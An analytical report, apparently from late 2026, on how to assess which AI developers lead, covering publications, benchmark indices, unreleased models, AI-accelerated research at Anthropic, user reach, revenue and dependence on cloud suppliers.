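Company papers may do well partly because companies are famous and have press offices. The earlier studies that Färber and Tampakis review disagree on this. One analysis of about 90,000 papers found that the citation advantage remained after accounting for a paper's year, topic and number of institutions, while another, covering 2004–2016, found company and university papers about equally good. Either way, the result supports paying attention to companies in general, but it does little to help an assessor choose between Google and OpenAI.

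### Why publications have become a weaker guide

Citations take years to build up. With the four-year window above, a paper from 2023 would not have its full count until the end of 2026, by which time several generations of models would have been released and replaced. The catalogues have also had gaps. Microsoft stopped adding to its Academic Graph in 2021, which left OpenAlex with fewer recent papers.

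Leading developers also keep more of their methods secret. Even in 2023, the figure for GPT-4's training run was an outside estimate. Assessors now have to infer most of the labs' compute from power use and spending. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published a report on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

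Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks. At OpenAI in 2020, McCandlish co-wrote the paper on scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves with more data and compute. That paper is one of the 26 innovations in the 2023 count, but a similar discovery at Anthropic today might never appear in such a count.

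This is only one case, and it doesn't show that the labs publish fewer papers overall. But a count of papers could easily miss the change, because a lab could publish as much as ever while holding back the few results its competitors would most like to copy.

### Researchers who move

Publication records credit the employer a researcher had at the time, so they become misleading when people leave. Noam Shazeer co-wrote the papers behind nine of the 26 innovations while at Google. He left in 2021 to co-found Character.AI, a chatbot company, and returned in 2024. While he was away, Google was still credited with his earlier work, although he was no longer doing research there. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, co-wrote the papers behind three of the other innovations while at OpenAI.

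Anthropic's early history suggests that people can take a technical position with them when they change firms. It started with many former OpenAI employees and had one of the largest training runs in the world within about two years. It also raised a great deal of money, so its staff don't fully explain this result. Older evidence points to a general movement of researchers from universities to companies. A 2021 study that Färber and Tampakis describe found that researchers were more likely to make this move if they worked on deep learning or had a higher average impact.

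Good evidence on recent moves between the labs is scarce. Epoch AI's archive of job postings shows which roles Anthropic and OpenAI want to fill, but not who takes them or where those people worked before. Meta's very large pay packages in 2025 show what it was willing to pay, but not how much its research improved. Anthropic may know more about its own staff. According to extracts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, from the newsletter thezvi, METR saw internal data that attributed progress to specific employees, but outsiders can't see it.

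An assessor can still use the 2023 results as a record of who laid the foundations of language models, but testing the models is a better way to find out who is ahead now.

### How benchmarks become one score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. A benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, and developers don't all report the same ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) addresses both problems by combining many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams.

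Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*. A model's expected score on a benchmark is then

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of about 145, but ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21 and WeirdML's is 0.08. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 more on WeirdML.

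Epoch AI estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores. A difficult benchmark is one on which otherwise strong models do badly, so nobody has to set its difficulty by hand. A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near the extremes carry little information. Epoch AI then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

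The result is a range of plausible values for each model. Barry (2026) writes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that Epoch AI adopted this approach to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. The uncertainty is large compared with the gaps between leading firms. In spring 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1, with a 90% range of 145.3 to 148.5, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6, with a range of 142.6 to 147.3. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gap between the two models equals about two months of progress. But their ranges overlap, and a gap of one point would be weak grounds for ranking one firm above another.

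ECI measures general ability. Epoch AI's *FAQ* notes that a highly specialised model can score low despite excelling in its own field. A firm that leads in biology or robotics could therefore look unimportant.

### Who leads in late 2026

Anthropic appeared to have a narrow lead in November 2026. Its Claude Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with a score of 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

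Results on individual benchmarks varied more. The scores in the table come from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

| Benchmark | Anthropic | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 65.5% | 61.2% |
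| AutomationBench (business workflows) | 51.4% (Fable 5.2) | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 (scientific research) | 74.6% (Mythos 5.2) | 68.1% | 64.8% |

Anthropic came first on the coding and science benchmarks, and Google came first on business workflows. OpenAI was second on two of the benchmarks and a distant third on the other. An assessor who cares most about AI speeding up research would give more weight to coding and science, and so rank OpenAI ahead of Google.

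The size of a lead is hard to judge from percentages alone, because a percentage point represents more progress on some benchmarks than on others. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE, Anthropic was 4.4 percentage points ahead of OpenAI. If FrontierSWE scores rise as quickly with ECI as ARC-AGI scores do, this lead would equal about one ECI point, or less than a month of progress at the recent rate. If they rise as slowly as WeirdML scores, it would equal about two months. Either way, the lead is small enough that one new release could reverse it.

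### Models the public can't use

Public rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, but developers have better ones in-house. METR's report described three unreleased Anthropic models, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August–September and Model 4 in September–October.

Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, is a variant of Model 3, according to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. So on the day Anthropic took the lead in public rankings, it already had a newer model that those rankings didn't include. METR had also tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the released version.

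A ranking of released models therefore partly measures how quickly each firm releases them. A developer that spends three months on safety tests will look further behind than one that spends three weeks, even if they finished training on the same day. Correcting for this would require similar information about OpenAI, Google and other firms, but METR's report covered only Anthropic.

### AI's share of the research

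Developers have begun to publish figures for how much of their research is done by AI. If AI can speed up the development of better AI, the firm that automates its research first could pull ahead of competitors with similar compute. A reliable measure of automation might then reveal such a lead earlier than any benchmark. The figures for Anthropic show that a reliable measure is still a long way off.

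| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 26% | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude "leads", August 2026 |
| 8 times | Code merged per day in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2021–2024 |
| About 12 times | Staff's average estimate of their own productivity with the best internal model, compared with no AI |
| 1.9 times | Rate of improvement on Anthropic's version of ECI since October 2025, compared with before |

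The 26% figure comes from Anthropic's own index, which was under 1% in February. Anthropic decides what counts as leading a piece of work and used its own models to make the ratings.

The amount of code is easier to check, but it is less closely related to research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that coding is only part of a researcher's job, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. He still calculates, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone have more than doubled the output of an Anthropic researcher. His calculation assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, which is questionable when AI writes much of it. Kwa adds that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

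Staff estimates are probably the least reliable. The figure of 12 comes largely from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence, according to Infobae. People answered with little effort, and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. METR (2026) had also criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in its review of the company's February risk report. It recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one.

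METR's estimate of 1.9 is the best of the four, because outsiders with access to internal data produced it. They spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 staff. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's overall judgement allows for a range of about 1.3 to 3. The estimate had been 1.7 with released models alone. According to Infobae, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and it attributed, with a lot of uncertainty, about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI.

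The estimate may be too high, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually slow. The public version also omits so much of the evidence that readers have to trust METR's judgement more than they should.

A company can also understate its own progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's finding that Anthropic's public risk report in August "overall understates" how much the company's progress was accelerating. A company about to list its shares may want investors to see rapid progress, but it may also want to avoid alarming regulators or reaching a limit in its own safety policy. An assessor therefore can't just adjust every company's figures downward.

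### Why these figures can't rank firms

The four figures for Anthropic all describe one company in one year, yet they include multiples from 1.9 to 12 and a percentage. Comparing companies is even harder because each one measures something different. Epoch AI has found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, was recently doubling roughly every month. That growth rate can't be compared with Anthropic's 26%. Usage might double because agents are doing more of the research, or because researchers are running more agents on the same problem and discarding most of the answers.

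Measuring every company's acceleration wouldn't be enough either, because acceleration compares each company only with its own past. Suppose Firm A speeds up from 6 to 12 points a year on a capability index, and Firm B from 14 to 21. Firm A's pace has doubled and Firm B's has risen by only 50%, but Firm B is still improving much faster.

Definitions also matter because companies attach consequences to them. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates its research, and the company decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed it. thezvi objected that Anthropic couldn't be confident in that decision given the findings METR had published days earlier. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Because Anthropic wrote the threshold and judges whether it has been crossed, its answer isn't a neutral measure for comparing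 it with OpenAI or Google.

An outside evaluator could rank several companies by applying one definition of AI-led research to all of them, with equal access to each and with unreleased models included. Until someone does this, the figures are mainly useful for tracking a single company over time, if it keeps the same definition.

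## Product reach and distribution capacity

A firm with a mediocre model may find it easier to get users than the firm with the best model if billions of people already use its other products. Reach is the number of people or organisations that use a firm's AI in a given period. Distribution capacity is the number that the firm could offer AI to, within a stated time, through products it already controls. The time limit distinguishes firms that could reach many users soon from those that would need decades.

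### Who could reach people, and who does

Apple has enormous distribution capacity but until recently had little reach in AI. It said in January 2026 that more than 2.5 billion of its devices were in active use. Yet Stratechery's *Checking In on AI and the Big Five*, a mid-2025 comparison of the largest technology companies, listed Apple's model as "None".

Apple began to use this capacity in September 2026, when it released iOS 27 with a rebuilt assistant called Siri AI. The update was free for the iPhone 11 and later, but the full assistant needed an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, according to IBTimes Australia's *Apple Releases iOS 27 With Long-Awaited Siri AI Overhaul*. Some users had to join a waiting list, the assistant worked only in English at first, and Apple set daily limits on features that run on its servers. *Gemini-Powered Siri* (Pritchard, 2026) adds that Apple left out the European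 Union. A figure of 2.5 billion potential users would therefore greatly overstate Apple's reach in 2026, though that reach will grow as people replace their phones.

Meta has used more of its distribution capacity. About 3.5 billion people opened at least one of its apps each day in late 2025, and Meta had put its assistant, Meta AI, in the search bars of WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg said in May 2025 that the assistant had a billion monthly users, about 20 months after its launch. Few products have spread so fast, but most of the people Meta could reach still weren't using the assistant in a given month.

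Microsoft can place AI in Windows, its office software and its cloud, and it had early access to OpenAI's models. But good distribution and a good model didn't guarantee that people would use the result. Stratechery judged that Microsoft's search engine, Bing, had gained little if any ground from adding OpenAI's models, and that startups such as Cursor had overtaken Microsoft's coding assistant, GitHub Copilot.

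OpenAI owns no operating system or social network, so its distribution capacity is not much larger than its reach. According to press accounts summarised in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), OpenAI told investors in November 2026 that ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers, or 8.5% of its weekly users. That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users, up from the roughly 900 million that TIME cited in April. OpenAI can give all of them a new feature within days, but many of them use ChatGPT on phones whose software Apple or Google controls.

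### What user counts hide

Four companies published user counts in October 2025, and the shared timing makes these counts easier to compare than most. All four counts are the companies' own claims, and no auditor checked them.

| Product | Claimed users, October 2025 | Counting period |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 800 million | Weekly |
| Gemini app | More than 650 million | Monthly |
| Meta AI | More than 1 billion | Monthly |
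| Microsoft's Copilot products | More than 150 million | Monthly |

The counts are more than a year old, and Alphabet had raised its count for Gemini to 750 million by February 2026. Claude is missing because Anthropic has mostly published counts of paying businesses.

Monthly counts make a product look bigger than weekly counts do. Suppose 100 people use an assistant every day and another 100 use it once a month. The monthly count is 200, but the weekly count is only about 123, because only about 23 of the occasional users will use it in any given week. If Gemini had that mix of users, its 650 million monthly users would have been about 400 million weekly users, half of ChatGPT's 800 million. Meta AI, with a billion monthly users, might also have had fewer weekly users than ChatGPT.

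User counts also mix people who chose an AI product with people who came across one in something they already used. On its October 2025 earnings call, Microsoft claimed 150 million users for its Copilots and 900 million for AI features across all its products. Google said in July 2025 that more than 2 billion people a month saw AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. Many of those people never asked for a summary but may still have believed it, so an assessor should count them when studying AI's effect on public knowledge, but probably not when studying demand for AI.

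Siri AI falls in between. IBTimes Australia reported that users have to opt in through the phone's settings, while HotHardware's *Apple Releases iOS 27 And macOS 27 Golden Gate* complained that users can no longer switch off the system's AI completely. Both can be right, since the software takes up space on the phone whether or not its owner turns on the assistant. In that case, counting installations would greatly overstate use.

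In a user count, a person who asks for a recipe once a week also counts the same as a programmer who has several AI agents working all day, though the programmer is delegating work and may use thousands of times as much computing. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), businesses mostly pay Anthropic by the token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes. Token counts would measure delegated work better, but an inefficient agent also uses more tokens, and companies rarely publish comparable totals.

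### Gemini inside Siri

Siri AI is difficult to attribute to one firm. Apple built it on models (five, by Pritchard's count) that it developed with Google's Gemini technology. Users see only Apple's product, so people surveyed about which AI they use would probably name Siri and not Google.

Apple decides which phones get Siri, in which languages, and whether it can read a user's messages and calendar. Google's influence comes earlier, through the abilities and perhaps some of the behavior of the Gemini models that Apple started from. It is better to record Siri's users as Apple's direct reach and list them separately as Google's reach as a supplier, without adding the two figures together. Adding Siri's users to Gemini's total would credit Google with Apple's decisions, but leaving Google out would hide the fact that a flaw in Gemini could appear in both companies' assistants.

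A supplier's reach is also less secure. In mid-2025 Stratechery welcomed Apple's deepening partnership with OpenAI and urged Apple to go further. By January 2026 Apple had chosen Google's models as the basis for its own. Apple could switch suppliers again, although rebuilding the assistant would take time.

Reported payments between Apple and Google suggest that Apple's distribution is worth much more than Google's AI model. Bloomberg reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay Google about $1 billion a year for a model to use in Siri. Evidence in the US search case showed that Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022, twenty times as much, mostly to be the default search engine in Apple's browser. The comparison isn't clean, because search brings in advertising money directly and Siri doesn't.

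The arrangement may also give Google little data. The companies said in January that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers. If that holds for Siri AI, Google will learn much less when someone asks Siri a question than when they ask the Gemini app the same question.

### How defaults create power over distribution

Many people keep whichever product is set as the default. An exclusive contract goes further by stopping a phone maker from also offering a rival product. A rich firm can buy both default placement and exclusivity, and the extra use brings in revenue and data that help it outbid others the next time.

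The best-documented example is Google's search engine. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta of the federal district court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through contracts of this kind. The contracts covered access points that handled about half of US searches. The court also heard that Bing handled about 80% of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, while Google dominated almost everywhere else. Part of that difference may reflect who uses Edge, because people who strongly prefer Google have often already installed another browser.

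Mehta extended his remedies to AI so that Google couldn't repeat in chatbots what it had done in search. In September 2025 he banned exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, the Chrome browser, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. He let Google keep paying for default placement because a ban would have hurt companies that depend on the money, such as the maker of the Firefox browser. His final judgment that December limited default deals, including those for AI apps, to one year. Google must also supply search rivals with data and results. *Google Makes Last DC Circ. Push Against DOJ's Search Win* (Koenig, 2026) reports that Google is contesting this requirement.

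Google can pay to make Gemini the default assistant on a phone, but it can't require the phone's maker to keep ChatGPT off it. Rivals can bid again for the default position each year, which helps only companies that can afford to match Google's offer.

Both sides have appealed. MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports that federal enforcers want the appeals court to stop Google sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others. Dreid's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* (2026) quotes the states' argument that without a ban on payments Google will remain "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". Koenig's *Search Rival, Advocates Back DOJ Against Google In DC Circ* (2026) reports that a group of academics, advocacy organisations and rivals told the court that the present remedies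 leave Google able to dominate AI as well as search.

Google replies that people chose the better product. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argued in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). But if Google is right about quality, it would have won most of these users without paying for them, so the size of its payments is hard to explain. It may have been paying to keep Microsoft from buying the same position.

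The DOJ and Google jointly asked the DC Circuit to hear oral argument as early as 9 December 2026 (Koenig, 2026, *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). Meanwhile, they are disputing in the trial court how to carry out the existing order.

An assessor should separate the distribution Google owns from the distribution it buys. A ban on paying for distribution would remove Google's paid default placement on iPhones, but Google would keep Android, Chrome and its own search page. The effect on Siri AI is less clear, because the remedies mainly concern the distribution of Google's own products, and Siri carries Apple's name.

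### Revenue and business use

Revenue shows how much customers value a firm's AI, and the evidence about revenue is now much better. Anthropic filed a public prospectus on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November. OpenAI has no public accounts, so its figures come from press reports of what it tells investors.

| Company | Revenue | Period | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $4.59 billion | 2025 | Annual accounts in the prospectus, which US rules require an auditor to check |
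| Anthropic | $16.96 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Amended prospectus, unaudited |
| OpenAI | About $10 billion | Third quarter of 2026 | Press reports, unnamed source |
| OpenAI | About $50 billion a year | Run rate, end of November 2026 | Press report |

*Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $1.38 billion a year earlier. OpenAI's quarterly revenue almost tripled over the same year, according to *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

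Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of its partner sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026), a Russian trade press report. If a customer pays $100 through a cloud company that keeps $30, Anthropic reports $100 and OpenAI may report $70. This difference would explain the whole gap only if partners had kept nearly $7 billion from Anthropic's sales that quarter, or a similar sum from OpenAI's. Anthropic is probably ahead by either method, but by less than the table suggests.

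Run rates are even less reliable. A run rate scales recent revenue, often one month's, up to a year, so OpenAI could have a run rate of $50 billion at the end of a quarter in which it had revenue of $10 billion. Press reports in September had put its recurring revenue near $70 billion a year. OpenAI's figure then fell to $50 billion, partly because of a change in accounting treatment, according to *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026). An assessor who used the earlier figure would have put OpenAI slightly ahead of Anthropic's third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year, instead of well behind it.

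OpenAI's annualized revenue held at about $50 billion for the two months through November, and its performance for the quarter was nearly 20% below plan, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). If December is similar, OpenAI's fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion. That would be 25% quarterly growth, about half the previous quarter's rate.

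Anthropic is especially strong among businesses. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 the year before, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). They included more than half of the Fortune 500, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). As a group, existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, even after accounting for those that left.

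These figures don't give a market share, because most large companies can buy from several AI developers. Business customers provide roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue, according to an analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and just over half of OpenAI's. Applying those shares to third-quarter revenue gives about $13.6 billion from businesses for Anthropic and a little over $5 billion for OpenAI. Google and Microsoft don't publish comparable figures, so the size of the whole market remains uncertain. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40% of businesses' spending on language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and so has an interest in that result, but Anthropic also leads OpenAI in the revenue data.

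Revenue can understate a firm's reach when people pay little or nothing for its products. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Some of the Chinese firms benefit from AI indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, so the comparison is a poor measure of how many people use their models.

### Does reach shape development?

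Many rankings give credit for users because they assume that reach today leads to better models tomorrow. The argument has four premises:

1. Users bring revenue.
2. Users bring data that helps to improve models.
3. Revenue and data lead to more compute and better models.
4. Better models bring more users.

If all four hold, a firm with more users will tend to pull further ahead, and reach is a good guide to who will develop transformative AI. Anthropic describes a similar strategy of improving its models through customer feedback and reinvesting its revenue in research, staff and computing, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026).

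How much revenue a firm earns from its users depends heavily on who they are. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's weekly users don't pay. OpenAI earned less than $5 billion from consumers in the third quarter, equivalent to roughly $17 a year per weekly user. Anthropic has about 250 customers that each pay at least $10 million a year, and $10 million is as much as OpenAI earns from about 600,000 weekly ChatGPT users. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in revenue with a much smaller consumer base, mainly by selling tools that do work for businesses.

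**Users bring data**, but the evidence for this benefit is thinner because developers don't disclose how much their models gain from users' conversations. OpenAI and Anthropic say they don't train on business customers' content by default. The customers who pay most may therefore supply the least training data, though they can still report problems. Stratechery attributed Google's data advantage to YouTube, its web index and years of scanning books, none of which depends on people using Gemini.

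**Revenue and data lead to better models.** Anthropic's revenue now clearly pays for its compute. Its computing and infrastructure costs were $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of revenue, down from 201% a year earlier. Until recently, investors were paying for much of that compute, and at OpenAI they still are. OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue, so customers covered less than half of its costs. Anthropic also raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors may care about current users mainly as evidence of future ones, so a convincing research lead might attract the same money.

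Wide reach can pay for a firm to try again after a failure, but it doesn't predict which firms will lead. Meta's social networks gave it billions of users, large profits and far more chips than Anthropic or OpenAI owned. It still released a disappointing model, Llama 4, in 2025, and then spent heavily on recruiting researchers from elsewhere. The profits from its reach arguably paid for this second attempt, which most companies that fell behind could not have afforded.

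**Better models bring more users.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes Anthropic's slower third-quarter growth partly to customers liking its models less at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. OpenAI's growth picked up that quarter, though it also cut prices. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47%, about the same percentage as OpenAI's, and by more in dollars ($5.4 billion against about $3.3 billion). Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises another possible explanation for the slowdown, that demand for Anthropic's products may be nearing saturation, and one quarter of data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

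Consumers seem to respond to quality less than businesses do. Stratechery observed in 2025 that Gemini scored very well in tests but was used less than its rivals. Businesses that pay by the token have more reason to compare models, and developers can often switch by changing a few lines of code.

Even if every premise is partly true, the loop may be too weak to keep a leader ahead. Suppose a firm with 10% more users earns 5% more revenue, buys 4% more research compute, and builds a model good enough to attract 2% more users. If users choose afresh each time, its lead shrinks from 10% to 2% in one round. If they mostly stay where they are, the lead will last longer, but because of habit rather than better models.

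Anthropic's growth supports a narrower version of the argument, in which paying customers who delegate a lot of work finance the next model. AI revenue and the share of it that goes into research therefore predict development better than the number of users does. Advertising could change this by making non-paying users more valuable. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by August they were on course to bring in $1 billion a year, about 2% of OpenAI's current revenue run rate.

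## Dependence between firms

Even a developer that can pay for computing power out of its revenue depends on a supplier, which is often a competitor. Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which build their own AI models. A firm that supplies, houses or funds a developer may be able to influence what the developer does, or it may have almost no influence, as when an electricity company powers a data centre without any say in what runs there.

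### Who relies on whom

In *The real winners of the AI Race* (2025), SOMO, a Dutch group that investigates multinational companies, traced where the 12 most valuable generative AI start-ups got their chips, computing infrastructure, data, data workers and capital. Eleven used Nvidia chips, ten relied on Amazon, Microsoft or Google for infrastructure, and nine sold their models through those companies' platforms.

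A few start-ups tried other ways of getting computing power. Elon Musk used his ownership of X and Tesla to get chips for xAI, which later built its own data centre but also rented capacity from Amazon and Oracle. Aleph Alpha, a German developer, built a modest data centre and rented extra capacity from smaller providers. Hugging Face trained one model on a French public supercomputer and another on Amazon's cloud. SOMO concluded that these routes suit only small projects or start-ups owned by Musk, the world's richest man.

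AI developers can also depend on cloud platforms to reach customers. EU institutions had a cloud contract with Amazon, so when the European Parliament chose Anthropic's Claude to run its historical archives, it could pick only from the models on Amazon's platform, even if a better one was available elsewhere.

SOMO's counts show which suppliers the start-ups use, but not how hard it would be to leave them. A start-up that spreads its work over three clouds counts the same as one tied by contract to a single cloud.

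The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that cloud owners profit no matter who builds the best model. If computing power stays scarce, they gain from controlling the supply. If models become more efficient and cheaper to run, people use them more, and cloud owners can sell more at a lower cost. Microsoft's behaviour fits this argument. It rushed to offer DeepSeek's models, which competed with those of its partner OpenAI, and agreed to host xAI's models while xAI's founder, Elon Musk, was suing Microsoft, according to SOMO.

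The argument that cloud companies profit whichever developer wins depends on demand for AI continuing to grow. A company that builds data centres and can't find enough customers for them will lose money whichever model is best. A company can also earn money from AI without controlling it. If Amazon profits whichever developer wins, it has less reason to care what any of them builds.

### When dependence gives influence

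A supplier can use a developer's dependence to influence it if four things are true:

1. The developer needs what the supplier provides.
2. The developer can't replace the supplier in time.
3. The supplier can credibly threaten to withhold it.
4. The supplier wants something from the developer that the threat could obtain.

If any of these is false, a threat probably won't work. The supplier may still have structural power over the developer, for example because it chooses where to build and which chips to install.

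### Microsoft and OpenAI

In the early years of their partnership, OpenAI needed Microsoft and couldn't replace it. According to AI Now, OpenAI got computing power at a fraction of the usual cost in return for billions of dollars of cloud commitments and a share of its future revenue. The original contract also barred OpenAI from using other clouds. Later, OpenAI could use them, but only if Microsoft had first declined to provide the capacity.

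Microsoft's most useful threat concerned OpenAI's plan to convert into a for-profit company, not computing. AI Now reported that Microsoft was in a position to block the conversion. OpenAI's board, in turn, could invoke a clause that would cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology, and OpenAI officials had reportedly proposed doing so.

The companies settled in October 2025. Microsoft (2025) announced that it supported the conversion and would hold about 27% of the new company, a stake worth roughly $135 billion. The companies amended the agreement again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Several terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly meaning AI that can match people at most kinds of work.

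| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choice of computing supplier | Microsoft gives up first refusal; OpenAI commits another $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud, Azure | Microsoft remains the "primary cloud partner" |
| Sale of OpenAI's models to software developers | Only on Azure until AGI | On any cloud, with new products normally reaching Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs to 2032, exclusive until AGI | Runs to 2032, not exclusive |
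| OpenAI's payments of a revenue share to Microsoft | Until an expert panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, with a cap, whatever happens with AGI |

Microsoft also gained from the 2026 change because it no longer has to pay OpenAI a share of revenue from the OpenAI products it resells, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026) reported.

Most of these terms are about money and sales, but each company also used the contract to restrict what the other could build. The 2025 announcement said that OpenAI was "now able" to release open-weight models that met certain capability criteria. This suggests that the earlier contract had restricted such releases, although OpenAI had already published two open-weight models that August. Microsoft became free to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared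 AGI, it had to keep its models within a computing limit.

OpenAI can now replace Microsoft's servers much more easily. When Amazon invested in OpenAI in February 2026, OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to its existing $38 billion cloud contract with Amazon, according to the Vietnamese site index.vn. Microsoft would now find it hard to win major concessions by threatening to withhold servers. OpenAI would also find it hard to retaliate by withholding its models, because Microsoft's licence to them lasts until 2032.

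### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Anthropic depends on Amazon and Google for both computing and sales. In the first half of 2026, 48% of its revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google by 2033, $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity.

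Having several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection. If Amazon raised its prices, Anthropic could send more of its new work to Google. It couldn't move everything quickly, though, because Amazon's and Google's chips need different software and neither company is likely to have enough idle capacity. Some of Anthropic's sales through Amazon would also be hard to move. A business might switch to buying Claude directly from Anthropic, but a customer in the European Parliament's position might not be able to.

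A threat by Amazon to stop supplying Anthropic would be hard to believe, because Amazon would lose so much. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's success added $16.8 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profit in the first quarter of 2026. Amazon was due to own 14.7% of Anthropic after its November listing, worth $135–150 billion at the planned share price, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Google was due to own 13.7%. Investors usually gain influence by buying a stake, but Amazon's stake makes its strongest threat as a supplier more expensive to carry out.

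Milder pressure is more plausible. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the cloud companies could favour their own models and could see its prices and commercial terms. Both cloud companies also want developers to use the chips they design, and Anthropic uses both on a large scale. Its use of these chips may be the clearest influence they have had on its technical decisions, although Anthropic also had a good reason to take whatever chips it could get.

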